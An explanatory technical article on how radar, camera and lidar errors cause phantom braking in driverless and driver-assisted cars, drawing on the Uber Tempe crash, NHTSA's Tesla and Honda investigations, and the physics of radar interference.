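# Sensor Failures in Driverless Cars: Radar Interference, Camera Artefacts and Reflections

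## How a car's sensors measure the road and how they go wrong

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes using measurements from sensors mounted on its body. Most designs combine cameras with radar, which sends out radio waves and analyses their echoes, and many add lidar, which uses laser light. The perception system consists of the hardware and software that turn these signals into a list of objects, free space and road markings. Driver-assistance systems, which steer or brake while a human remains responsible for driving, use much the same sensors. They are far more common than driverless cars, so most public evidence about sensor errors in traffic comes from them.

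A perception system can report an object or hazard that is not there, which is a false positive, or miss one that is, which is a false negative. Engineers and drivers use the term "phantom braking" when the automation brakes with no real hazard ahead, whatever the cause.

### From sensor to brake

A driverless car processes a sensor measurement in several stages before it brakes in response. One of the fullest public descriptions of these stages comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed what the software did in a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator was on board to take over in an emergency.

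In the measurement stage, each sensor converts radio waves or light into numbers. Detection software then picks out the parts of the signal that stand out enough to count as objects. Tracking software links detections from successive moments and works out each object's heading and speed. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. In the Uber car, this stage also labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The planning software then predicts each object's path and, if it crosses the car's own, changes course or applies the brakes. The order varies between designs, and some fuse the sensor data before tracking.

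In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled the detection a vehicle. The lidar detected the pedestrian 0.4 seconds later, and the software labelled that detection an unknown object. Over the next few seconds the label switched repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. Each switch discarded the tracking history, so the software kept predicting that the object would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system logged no sensor failure during the trip, and two kinds of sensor had detected the pedestrian in good time. A wrong braking decision alone is therefore weak evidence that a sensor misread the road.

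### How a chirp radar finds distance, speed and angle

Most car radars today are chirp radars, also called FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous wave) radars. They work at around 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. The transmitter sends a tone that rises steadily in frequency, the chirp. An echo comes back after a short delay, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the two signals and obtains their difference, the beat frequency:

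beat frequency = 2 × range × chirp slope / c

Here c is the speed of light, and the chirp slope is the bandwidth of the sweep divided by its duration. A radar that sweeps 300 MHz in 30 microseconds has a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond. If an object is 75 m ahead, the signal travels 150 m there and back, which takes 0.5 microseconds. In that time the transmitter's frequency has risen by 5 MHz, so the beat frequency is 5 MHz. Several objects ahead produce several beat frequencies at once, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, shows a separate peak for each distance.

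Two objects merge into one peak if their ranges differ by less than c / (2 × bandwidth), which is 0.5 m in this example. *SpINRv2* (2025), a paper on reconstructing scenes from radar data, points out that this resolution depends on the bandwidth alone, so a longer chirp does not improve it.

The radar measures a frequency and calculates a distance from it. That distance is correct if the signal is the radar's own and travelled directly to the object and back. Any other signal that produces a steady 5 MHz beat will look like an object at 75 m. An object that appears in the data where there is nothing is called a ghost target.

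The radar measures speed by repeating the chirp. An article in Microwave Journal says a typical chirp lasts 10 to 100 microseconds and a block of chirps lasts several dozen milliseconds. A car closing at 20 m/s moves 0.6 mm nearer between two chirps sent 30 microseconds apart, which shortens the round trip by 1.2 mm. The beat frequency hardly changes, but 1.2 mm is almost a third of a wavelength, so the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle) shifts by about 110 degrees. A second Fourier transform, taken across the block of chirps, converts this steady shift into speed. Longer blocks give finer speed measurements, and a 20-millisecond block can separate objects whose speeds differ by about 0.1 m/s.

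Motion also shifts the beat frequency by about 10 kHz at 20 m/s, which moves the apparent range in the example by about 15 cm. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (Aydogdu, Carvajal and colleagues, 2019) describes how the processing corrects this error once the speed has been determined.

Radar measured this way gives only an object's speed along the line of sight. A pedestrian walking straight across the road ahead has nearly the same closing speed as a lamp post behind them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that, to recover the sideways motion, software has to follow the object over time or use geometry or other sensors.

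A radar measures direction by comparing the signals received at several antennas. An echo from the left reaches the left-hand antennas a fraction of a cycle before the right-hand ones, and the phase difference gives the angle. The chirp does not help with this measurement. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) explains that the spacing of the antennas sets the limits on angle. A wider array separates directions more finely.

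Car radars often measure vertical angle poorly. Cars move in a plane, so most automotive radar arrays prioritise horizontal angle over vertical, according to Kabuli and Foster (2025) in *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar*. Many older car radars have only a horizontal row of antennas and cannot measure height at all. Without height, a radar cannot show whether the car can pass under, through or over a detected object, such as a bridge or a sewer cover.

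Kabuli and Foster used an off-the-shelf radar board with three transmitting and four receiving antennas. These act like an array of twelve antennas, arranged in two layers a quarter of a wavelength apart. By their formula, the phase difference between the layers is 180 degrees times the sine of the elevation angle. If the underside of a bridge is 100 m ahead and 5 m above the radar, the elevation angle is 2.9 degrees and the phase difference is about 9 degrees, compared with zero for a stopped truck at the radar's own height. A modest amount of noise can obscure that 9-degree difference. If the bridge and the truck also have the same range and speed, a two-layer array gives one blended height for both.

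Stronger signals help radar measure height. By combining echoes collected over a metre of travel, Kabuli and Foster measured a reflector's height as 33.9 cm when it was mounted at 33 cm and as 62.8 cm when it was mounted at 63 cm, though at short range in a test chamber. Newer "4D" radars, which measure range, speed and both angles, add antennas in the vertical direction, but Wu and colleagues write that the array's size, calibration and sidelobes still limit accuracy in height. Sidelobes are weak responses to strong echoes from directions other than the one the radar is examining.

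This processing produces a large map of signal strength by range, speed and angle, most of it noise. A detector usually reduces the map to a short list of points. The common method, constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, estimates the noise around each cell of the map and keeps the cell only if its signal exceeds that noise by a set factor. The detector discards everything weaker, so later software cannot use it. For this reason, *RadarXFormer* (2026), an object detector that fuses radar with camera images, uses the radar map before thresholding.

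### Cameras and lidar

A camera contains a lens, a colour filter, a sensor chip and an image processor. *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci) describes the chip as a regular grid of millions of tiny receivers, or photosites, each of which builds up charge in proportion to the light that hits it. Photosites measure the amount of light but not its colour, so a filter covers each block of four with two green elements, one red and one blue. The processor then estimates the two missing colours at every point from the neighbours, which means that two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are estimates.

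An image is a set of samples taken at fixed points in space over a short period, the exposure. Detail finer than the spacing of these points can appear as a coarse pattern that is not in the scene, an effect called aliasing. A lamp that switches on and off quickly can be dark for the whole exposure.

Many sensor chips also expose and read their rows one after another, a design known as a rolling shutter. If reading the full image takes 20 milliseconds, the bottom row shows the scene 20 milliseconds later than the top row. A car crossing at 10 m/s moves 20 cm in that time, so its upright edges lean in the image. A light that flickers during the readout can leave bright and dark bands across the image, because some rows are exposed while the light is on and others while it is off.

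With a single camera, software has to estimate distance from an object's apparent size, its position in the image and patterns learned from training data. With two cameras set apart, it can calculate distance by triangulation. The Uber car had such a pair for long-range forward vision.

Lidar measures distance directly, usually by sending out a short pulse of laser light and timing its return. A pulse that comes back after 0.5 microseconds has hit something 75 m away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. Because the laser beam is narrow, lidar determines direction, including height, much more finely than an ordinary car radar. By sweeping its beam or using several, it builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. The lidar on the Uber car's roof covered the full circle to a distance of over 100 m. The calculated position of a point is correct only if the light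 travelled straight out and straight back. A mirror-like surface can send the pulse off in another direction. The lidar then records nothing or, if the light hits an object and returns by the same detour, a point in the wrong place.

### Three causes of a wrong reading

The simplest cause is a broken part. Ceccarelli and Secci listed the ways each component of a vehicle camera can fail, including dead pixels, a cracked lens, condensation, and a processor that skips one of its corrections. Faults like these tend to persist (a dead pixel, for example, stays at the same spot in every image), so self-tests have a fair chance of finding them. In the US, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires these systems to check continuously for malfunctions and to warn the driver when they find one.

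A sensor can also work as designed and still produce a wrong result. It correctly measures what reaches its antenna or lens, but the processing relies on an assumption that does not hold. The signal may have come from another car's radar or bounced off a guardrail on its way, or the scene may have contained finer detail than the camera's pixel grid could sample. Radar interference, reflections and camera artefacts are all errors of this kind. Replacing the sensor with a new one of the same type does not fix them, and the fault log may be empty. Safety engineers call a circumstance that causes such an error a triggering condition, a term from the standard ISO 21448.

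The distinction between these two causes is partly conventional. Ceccarelli and Secci count rain, dirt, ice and lens flare as camera failures, even though the electronics may be working perfectly. The US braking standard also treats an obstructed sensor as a malfunction.

The remaining cause is deliberate deception, which can exploit the same physics. A ghost target from another radar requires enough power and a match in timing, waveform and frequency. Two unrelated cars would match only by coincidence, but an attacker can arrange it by sending a copy of the victim's chirp, delayed to correspond to the desired distance. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) examines attacks on this type of radar. Research on attacks can therefore show which false readings are physically possible, but not how often they arise by accident.

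### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed objects

Every detector needs a threshold, and noise makes any threshold a compromise. In a simple case from textbook radar theory, the noise in each cell varies at random and the echo fluctuates from one measurement to the next. Each frame that Kabuli and Foster recorded had 256 chirps of 512 samples for each transmitting antenna, which would give a map of about 131,000 cells. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold.

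| Threshold (multiple of average noise power) | False detections per map | Chance of detecting an echo 20 times the noise | Chance of detecting an echo 100 times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | about 1,300 | 80% | 96% |
| 9.2 | about 13 | 65% | 91% |
| 13.8 | about 0.13 | 52% | 87% |

Raising the threshold from the top row's value to the bottom row's removes nearly all the false detections, but it also lowers the chance of catching the weaker echo in a single measurement from four in five to about one in two. Improving both columns requires a better signal, and the signal weakens with distance. In the radar equation that Aydogdu and colleagues use, the power of an echo falls with the fourth power of range, so doubling the distance cuts it to a sixteenth. Pedestrians and cyclists reflect less than cars, so their echoes drop below the threshold at shorter distances.

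The same choice arises at later stages. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row before confirming an object removes many random errors but takes longer to confirm real objects. Uber's software used a drastic form of this delay, withholding braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, it checked the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they would cause. In the Tempe crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 m during it. By then the system could no longer have avoided the collision within its braking limits, but braking immediately could have reduced the speed of impact.

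The fear of false alarms has some basis, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be struck from behind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected emergency braking in Honda CR-V and Accord cars and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which covers a separate inquiry into two other Honda models, lists three crashes and eight injuries. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes a federal investigation of 18 complaints about Freightliner heavy trucks, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane.

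In July 2026 the US auto-safety regulator closed its inquiry into phantom braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas, judging the demonstrated safety risk to be low. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), the braking generally did not create a significant risk of rear-end collisions, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 after software updates. However, all these cases involve vehicles with a human driver, who can cut a false stop short by pressing the accelerator. The complaint counts also do not show how many of the events began with a sensor.

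The US braking standard tests for both errors, failing to brake and braking needlessly. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian dummy. It must also drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked vehicles, without adding 0.25 g or more of braking. The rule was to bind most manufacturers from September 2029, but the regulator has since proposed a delay to September 2031. The carmakers' association argues that the standard as written would make cars behave erratically, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama. The regulator had earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The tests take place on a dry track with no rain, fog, low sun ahead, or overhead bridges or signs, so they omit many of the conditions that most easily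 mislead sensors.

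## Tracing an unexpected braking event to its cause

A driver who reports phantom braking usually knows only that the car slowed down and that the road looked clear. The driver cannot see what, if anything, the perception system detected. To find out, an investigator starts from the brake command, works back through the stored data to the sensors, and then tries to reproduce the event on the road. The method applies to both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, but the two US investigations that best show its limits, of Tesla and Honda cars, both concern driver assistance.

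### Saving the data

The investigator has to save the data before anyone repairs, resets or updates the car. *Honda recalls 635,808 vehicles over software that can cut steering assist* (LaCapria, 2026) describes a steering case in which such data was lost. Honda received the first report of failing power steering in November 2021, but dealers or the supplier had deleted the error codes, so the returned parts seemed to be fine. The supplier did not identify the failure until August 2025. The steering software sometimes tried to divide by zero, and a second software error then switched off the assistance. Honda reproduced the problem that December with the help of dashcam footage.

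In its *Request for Info* (2020), Honda asked dealers to contact the company before attempting any repair on Accord, CR-V and Odyssey vehicles with complaints of unexpected braking, so that it could collect data from the vehicles.

The most useful data are recorded as close to the sensor as possible. A list of objects may show that the radar reported something at 75 m, but only the raw signal can show whether an echo or a burst of interference produced the report. But raw data take up a lot of space. One frame from the radar board that Kabuli and Foster used contains about 1.6 million samples, or 3 MB at two bytes each. An 8-megapixel camera producing 12-bit raw images at 30 frames a second generates 360 MB every second. One solution is to overwrite the memory continuously and save the last half minute or so when the car brakes hard. If only braking above 0.4 g triggers a save, the raw data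 from milder phantom events are lost.

The investigator also needs a description of the event. When NHTSA (2022) questioned Tesla about phantom braking, it asked for the software, firmware and hardware versions in each incident, the speed before and after, the average and maximum deceleration, any video, and the "target detected". Position, lane, direction of travel, weather and nearby traffic are also useful. All the recordings should share one clock, because the next step depends on the order of events.

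### From the brake command back to a sensor

Several functions can slow a car, and the log should show which one did. Emergency braking responds to an imminent collision, while adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. In the Teslas under investigation, emergency braking comes with audible and visual warnings, according to NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2026). If the driver remembers no warning, emergency braking probably wasn't the cause.

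If the planning software braked for an object, the investigator traces that object back through fusion and tracking to its first detection, which identifies the sensor that reported it first. Small time differences mean little, since a radar that updates 20 times a second can lag 50 milliseconds behind a camera because of its schedule. The first sensor to report an object may also be right, as in the Tempe crash, where the radar detected the pedestrian before the lidar did.

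The investigator next replays the unchanged recording through the same software version. If the software does not brake, the recording is incomplete or the outcome depends on timing that the replay fails to reproduce, and further replays will prove little. If it does brake, the investigator masks the suspect sensor and runs the replay again.

If masking a sensor makes the braking disappear, the braking depended on that sensor's data, but the data may still have been correct. Masking the radar would also remove the braking for a real pedestrian whom only the radar could detect, so the investigator needs separate evidence that the road was clear. Masking an entire sensor can also switch the software into a more cautious mode, which makes the comparison less reliable. Deleting only the suspect detection avoids this problem.

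A car that relies on cameras alone has no second type of sensor to compare them with, so the investigator can instead edit the recorded images before replaying them, for example by painting ordinary road surface over the edge of a shadow. In either case, the replay is reliable only up to the first brake command, because after that the recorded car slows down regardless of what the replayed software decides.

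### Returning to the place

A replay shows which data the software used, but often not what produced them. To find out, the investigator drives the same stretch again in the same lane and direction, at the same speed and with the same software version. The first visits should be at the same time of day and within a few days of the event, because the sun's path changes with the season. After 16 February, for example, the sun does not follow the same path again until late October. Later visits should be made both in darkness and under an overcast sky.

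One pass without braking proves very little. If the car brakes on one pass in ten, an investigator needs 29 passes for a 95% chance of seeing it brake, because the chance of 29 passes without braking is 0.9^29, or just under 0.05. If it brakes on half of passes, five are enough.

Once the braking recurs, the investigator changes the lane, the speed, the nearby traffic or the cleanliness of the lens, one at a time, because changing two together would make it unclear which one mattered. The investigator then restores the original condition. If the braking stops when the car changes lane and resumes when it moves back, chance is an unlikely explanation.

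### Signatures and where they overlap

The circumstances of an event often suggest where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What can look the same | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs at one spot, day and night | Radar echo from a bridge, barrier or other structure | Wrong map entry, or a bend that puts neighbouring traffic straight ahead | Replay without the radar detection, then without the map |
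| Recurs only at certain sun angles | Glare or shadow in the camera image | Traffic typical of that hour | Same hour under an overcast sky |
| Brief, near other radar-equipped cars, not tied to a spot | Radar interference | A car cutting in, or an echo by way of a passing truck | Look for a burst of noise in the raw radar signal |
| At night near LED lamps or signs | Flicker in the camera image | Reflections of the same lamps | Step through the raw images one by one |
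| On wet roads | Mirror-like reflection | Spray or dirt on the sensor | Clean the sensor and repeat |
| Same position in the sensor's view wherever the car goes | Dirty, damaged or misaligned sensor | Reflection from the car's own windscreen or bodywork | Clean, realign or swap the sensor |
| Begins with a new software version, or stops after a restart | Software | Change of season, or of sensors in the same update | Replay one recording on both versions |

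A braking event tied to one place resembles Nissan's well-known false braking at metal structures. But a steel bridge also casts shadows, so it can mislead cameras as well as radar. The owner of a 2020 Tesla Model 3 described such a place in a complaint reproduced on VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11624533*. The bridge's cross-members cast shadows on the cameras behind the windscreen, and the owner suggested that the pulsing light upset the automatic adjustment of image brightness. If the beams were 5 m apart, a car at 25 m/s would pass five of them every second. The theory is plausible, but the complaint includes no test of it, and the same stretch of road had a metal barrier beside it. Driving there at night would remove the sun's shadows while leaving the metal in place.

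In winter, rush hour often coincides with a low sun, so either glare or radar interference could explain a braking event at 5 pm among many other cars. Raw radar data can help to tell the two apart, as can driving at the same hour under cloud.

### Causes in software alone

Some unexpected braking occurs even though the sensors worked correctly. Cruise-control software may slow the car because its map contains the wrong speed limit. Tracking software may keep an old detection too long, or wrongly predict that a car in the next lane will move into this one. In Tempe, the software kept changing its label for a pedestrian whom both radar and lidar had detected, and so predicted the pedestrian's path incorrectly. A replay can expose such errors because the sensor data match the video but the software's model of the road does not.

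Comparing software versions also helps. A draft letter by NHTSA (2024) requested a chart of Tesla's software release dates against the number of affected cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), the letter the agency sent, added newer Model 3 and Model Y cars as a comparison group. NHTSA had earlier asked whether malfunctions recurred within the same drive and after a restart. A problem that disappears after a restart is more likely to come from stuck software than from a feature of the road, such as a bridge.

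However, a software fix does not prove that software caused the braking. Engineers can prevent or reduce braking for a ghost target by raising the detection threshold, requiring more consecutive detections or limiting the braking force, even though the false echo still reaches the antenna.

### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022, records 354 complaints in nine months and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. By the time the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, for a total of 25,900 after the agency removed duplicates.

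The complaints typically describe a loss of 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Losing 10 mph over three seconds takes about 0.15 g of deceleration, while losing 20 mph in one second takes about 0.9 g, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* includes one owner's account of a car slowing from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, which implies at least 0.5 g. NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

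Two observations in the closing report point towards the cameras. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and some of the patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing the radar could explain braking at shadows, because a radar that detects nothing ahead can override a camera that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

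Neither observation establishes an optical cause. People often use cruise control on highways by day and in good weather. If 70% of the miles driven with it on are sunny, about 70% of complaints will mention sun even if light has no effect. To find an effect, an analyst would need the distance driven with the system on in each kind of light. NHTSA requested the total distance for each car, but no breakdown by conditions. The switch to cameras alone also brought new software, and the wave of complaints to the agency began only in November 2021, some months after the switch.

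Tesla probably holds better evidence. In its July 2024 letter, NHTSA referred to 148 clips from a numbered investigation that had already classified them as false-positive slowdowns. For each clip, the agency requested the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speeds before and after. Those figures help measure how dangerous the braking was, but they don't identify its cause. Two years earlier, NHTSA had asked Tesla to state the failure mechanism behind each condition that could cause unnecessary braking. It had also asked about Tesla's tests on metal bridges, shadow patterns and horizon glare. The public file contains no answer that names a cause. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked for the marked parts of its final response to be kept secret permanently, arguing that they reveal how its software works and how it investigates incidents.

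Publicity affected the number of complaints. According to NHTSA, complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and related media reports. The Washington Post had brought the subject to a wider audience shortly before the case opened (Electrek, 2022). The closing report lists 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, 40 fewer than the opening report gave for the same date. By 4 May there were 758. Roughly five or six complaints a day arrived after the case opened, slightly more than in the weeks before, although Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March. Owners may have been reporting older events after reading about the investigation.

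Reports fell after the updates and kept falling into 2026, with only three in the first half of the year. The updates probably explain part of the fall, but reports could also have dropped because publicity faded and owners got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. NHTSA stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. A separate NHTSA inquiry covers Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

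### The Honda investigation

The Honda case concerns emergency braking by a system with both radar and camera, so a lack of radar cannot explain it. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in February 2022 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA24002, in April 2024. CarComplaints.com's *Honda Collision Mitigation Braking System Problems Investigated* says the investigation covers nearly 3 million CR-V and Accord vehicles and nearly 2,900 reports. Those reports include 47 possibly related crashes, whereas the Tesla case has far more reports but no identified crash. The difference may be partly due to the function involved, since emergency braking generally slows a car harder than cruise control does.

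Honda argued that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. According to NHTSA, many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence against a fault, because a car that brakes falsely once every 1,000 km on average has about a 2% chance of doing so on a 20 km test drive. Without a recording of the original event, the dealer has nothing else to examine.

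On 24 July 2026 Honda announced a software update for adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and the system that keeps the car from leaving the road. In *Product Update*, a message to dealers, Blank (2026) blamed "software programming issues" for possible unexpected deceleration and said that the repair required no parts. A week later, Honda's revised bulletin, also titled *Product Update* (2026), said the update was meant to enhance the "driver experience" by changing when the car slows down or by how much.

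Honda evidently does not think it has to replace sensors. The bulletin does not indicate what the radar or camera reported before the false braking, so the new software might correct a programming error or require stronger evidence of an obstacle before braking. If it requires stronger evidence, the car could also brake later for a real obstacle, but Honda published no figures with the bulletin that would show whether it does.

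The update applies to 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs, while the investigation covers both models through model year 2022. As of early December 2026, no closing report for EA24002 appears to be public, and the case may still be open.

### Test drivers hurt at Waymo and Zoox

There is less evidence from cars designed to drive themselves. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published findings from US workplace-safety records on test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, the robotaxi companies of Alphabet and Amazon. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises the findings, which include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. A human was on board to supervise the car in every case.

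According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking. In Phoenix, a car braked without explanation and its test driver then missed over 150 days of work. Cars also braked hard for no clear reason on at least two other occasions. But a correct detection can lead to the same kind of injury record as a false one. In another case the article describes, a Waymo braked for children in its path, and its test driver was off work for 175 days.

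Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist, and told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Some stops were instead what the company calls "nogo" events, in which, according to BGR, an internal problem shuts down the whole automated system and the car stops suddenly. To the driver, this may feel just like braking for a ghost target, even though the sensors may have reported nothing false.

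Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven in testing. Neither company said in its reply how many of the stops were false. Sudden stops can also endanger people outside the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles ran into the back of two cars that had braked suddenly.

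### Why these records rarely identify a sensor

Employers keep injury records to document harm to workers, so they may record a driver's whiplash and time off work but have no reason to include radar detections. A complaint adds what the driver saw, but the driver may have missed a pedestrian at the kerb or a car two lanes away that briefly drifted towards them. A complaint of phantom braking therefore means that the driver saw no hazard, and only a recording can confirm that there was none.

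Even the detailed list that NHTSA sent to Tesla has no field for the sensor that reported the target. The agency separately requested logs and images that could identify the sensor, but outsiders cannot check them if the manufacturer keeps them confidential.

Crashes and braking events are also hard to count. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that the institute had to remove hundreds of redundant records from driverless-car crash reports before it could compare crash rates. The institute also found that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. Complaints from car owners, by contrast, undercount brief slowdowns because many people never report them.

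Complaints also overrepresent false positives, which startle drivers and may prompt them to file a report. When a sensor misses a real object, the driver often brakes in time without knowing that the system failed to detect it, so nobody complains. Reports of phantom braking may therefore fall after an update even if the system is missing more objects, and an investigator would have to look for those misses in recorded drives.

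## How one car's radar disturbs another's

Most car radars transmit between 76 and 81 GHz without coordinating with one another. In traffic, a radar can therefore receive another car's signal along with its own echoes. This interference can create a ghost target or hide a real object, depending mainly on how closely the two radars' chirps match.

### Why another radar's signal is so strong

An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal spreads twice, on the way to the object and on the way back. A signal that comes directly from another car's radar spreads only once, so it weakens with the square of the distance.

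Buller, Garbarino and colleagues, in *Estimating Expected Levels of Mutual Interference in Automotive Radar*, set out the standard formula for each case. The direct signal from a radar at distance Ri arrives with the power

P × G² × λ² / ((4π)² × Ri²)

and the echo from an object at distance R arrives with the power

P × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

Here P is the transmitted power, λ is the wavelength, and G is the antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates power in one direction. The radar cross-section σ measures in square metres how strongly the object reflects. If the two radars are equal, dividing the first formula by the second cancels P, G and λ:

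direct signal / echo = 4π × R⁴ / (σ × Ri²)

Simulations commonly give a car a radar cross-section of 10 m². If the car ahead and an oncoming radar are both 100 m away, the oncoming radar's direct signal is about 12,600 times as strong as the echo from the car ahead. That is a difference of 41 dB, on a logarithmic scale where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of 100. For a pedestrian, whose cross-section Aydogdu and colleagues put at 0.1 to 1 m², the ratio is between 126,000 and 1.26 million.

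The calculation assumes that the two radars point straight at each other along a clear path, and that the receiver accepts all of the other radar's signal. In traffic, vehicles often block the path and many radars point elsewhere. Two radars also disturb each other only if they use the same frequencies at the same time. If each sweeps 300 MHz from a random starting frequency, the two sweeps overlap in frequency in about two thirds of cases in a band 1 GHz wide, but in only about one eighth of cases in a band 5 GHz wide.

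Interference can also reach a radar by bouncing off another vehicle. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this that accounts for the signal spreading both before and after the reflection. If two cars drive side by side, each 40 m behind the same truck, the interference that one receives from the other off the truck is far weaker than a direct signal, but it still matters because it is about as strong as the car's own echo from the truck.

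### How interference creates a ghost target

The example chirp in the first section rose by 10 MHz per microsecond for 30 microseconds. An echo from 75 m away returned after 0.5 microseconds and produced a beat frequency of 5 MHz.

Suppose another radar transmits an identical chirp, which arrives 0.5 microseconds after the receiving radar starts its own. The incoming frequency then stays 5 MHz below the outgoing one, so the radar measures a 5 MHz beat and reports an object at 75 m.

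The position of this ghost target depends little on where the other car is. If that car is 30 m away, its signal takes 0.1 microseconds to arrive, so its radar must have started 0.4 microseconds after the receiving radar. If it had started another 0.2 microseconds later, the ghost would have appeared at 105 m.

A clear ghost requires several coincidences. If the receiver accepts beat frequencies within 10 MHz of zero, the other chirp has to arrive no more than one microsecond before or after the radar's own. Chirps that start at random times and repeat every 30 microseconds have about a one in 15 chance of doing so. The radars must also repeat their chirps at the same interval. If one repeats every 30 microseconds and the other every 31, the offset between their chirps shifts by a microsecond each time, and no steady peak builds up. Even with matching settings, a difference of one part per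 million between the radars' clocks moves the ghost by 150 m every second, so tracking software has a good chance of rejecting it.

When everything matches, the ghost is very strong. Radar processing amplifies a real echo relative to noise by adding up many samples in step, and it amplifies a matching signal from another radar just as much. In the example with both cars at 100 m, the ghost would still be 12,600 times as strong as the real car's echo after processing.

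A slight mismatch between the two radars' chirp slopes blurs the ghost target. A 1% difference makes the beat frequency drift by 3 MHz during the chirp, which smears the peak over 45 m, or about 90 of the radar's half-metre range cells. Each cell then receives about a ninetieth of the power, which is still about 140 times that of the real car's echo. Aydogdu and colleagues explain that such interference can mask even a car, but only within part of the radar's map of range and speed.

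### How interference raises the noise floor

Now suppose the other radar's chirp rises by 20 MHz per microsecond instead of 10. On a graph of frequency against time, the two chirps are lines of different steepness that cross at one moment. The difference between their frequencies is zero at the crossing and grows by 10 MHz every microsecond on either side. A filter in the receiver removes differences greater than 10 MHz, so the interference gets through only within one microsecond of the crossing and spoils about 2 of the chirp's 30 microseconds.

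This short burst contains many frequencies, so the Fourier transform spreads its power over all distances instead of forming one peak. The second transform, taken across the block of chirps, also spreads it over many speeds. This raises the noise floor, the level of background signal below which the radar cannot detect an echo.

Signal processing offsets much of the interference. A radar that takes 600 samples in each of 256 chirps combines about 154,000 samples. Those of a real echo add up in phase, while the interference bursts add up at random. By a rule of thumb from Aydogdu and colleagues, the echo of a car at 100 m would, after processing, be about 180 times as strong as the interference from an equivalent radar at the same distance, even if the other radar's signal crossed every chirp.

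The echo from a pedestrian at 100 m would exceed the interference by much less. It would be 18 times as strong as the interference if the pedestrian's cross-section were 1 m², and less than twice as strong if it were 0.1 m². At the highest threshold in the first section's table, 13.8 times the average noise, the radar would detect the stronger echo in about half of its measurements and the weaker one in fewer than 1 in 100. These figures treat the interference as ordinary noise, but Aydogdu and colleagues warn that it can impair detection more than an equal rise in ordinary noise would.

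They reached a similar result for a whole road. In their example of a six-lane highway where every car has radar, the receiving radar could still detect a car 150 m away but would have trouble detecting a pedestrian more than 50 m away.

### Which effect is more common

Two chirps raise the noise floor if they cross within the band, but they create a ghost only if their slopes are nearly equal and their timing is close. A raised noise floor should therefore be much more common than a ghost among radars with varied settings.

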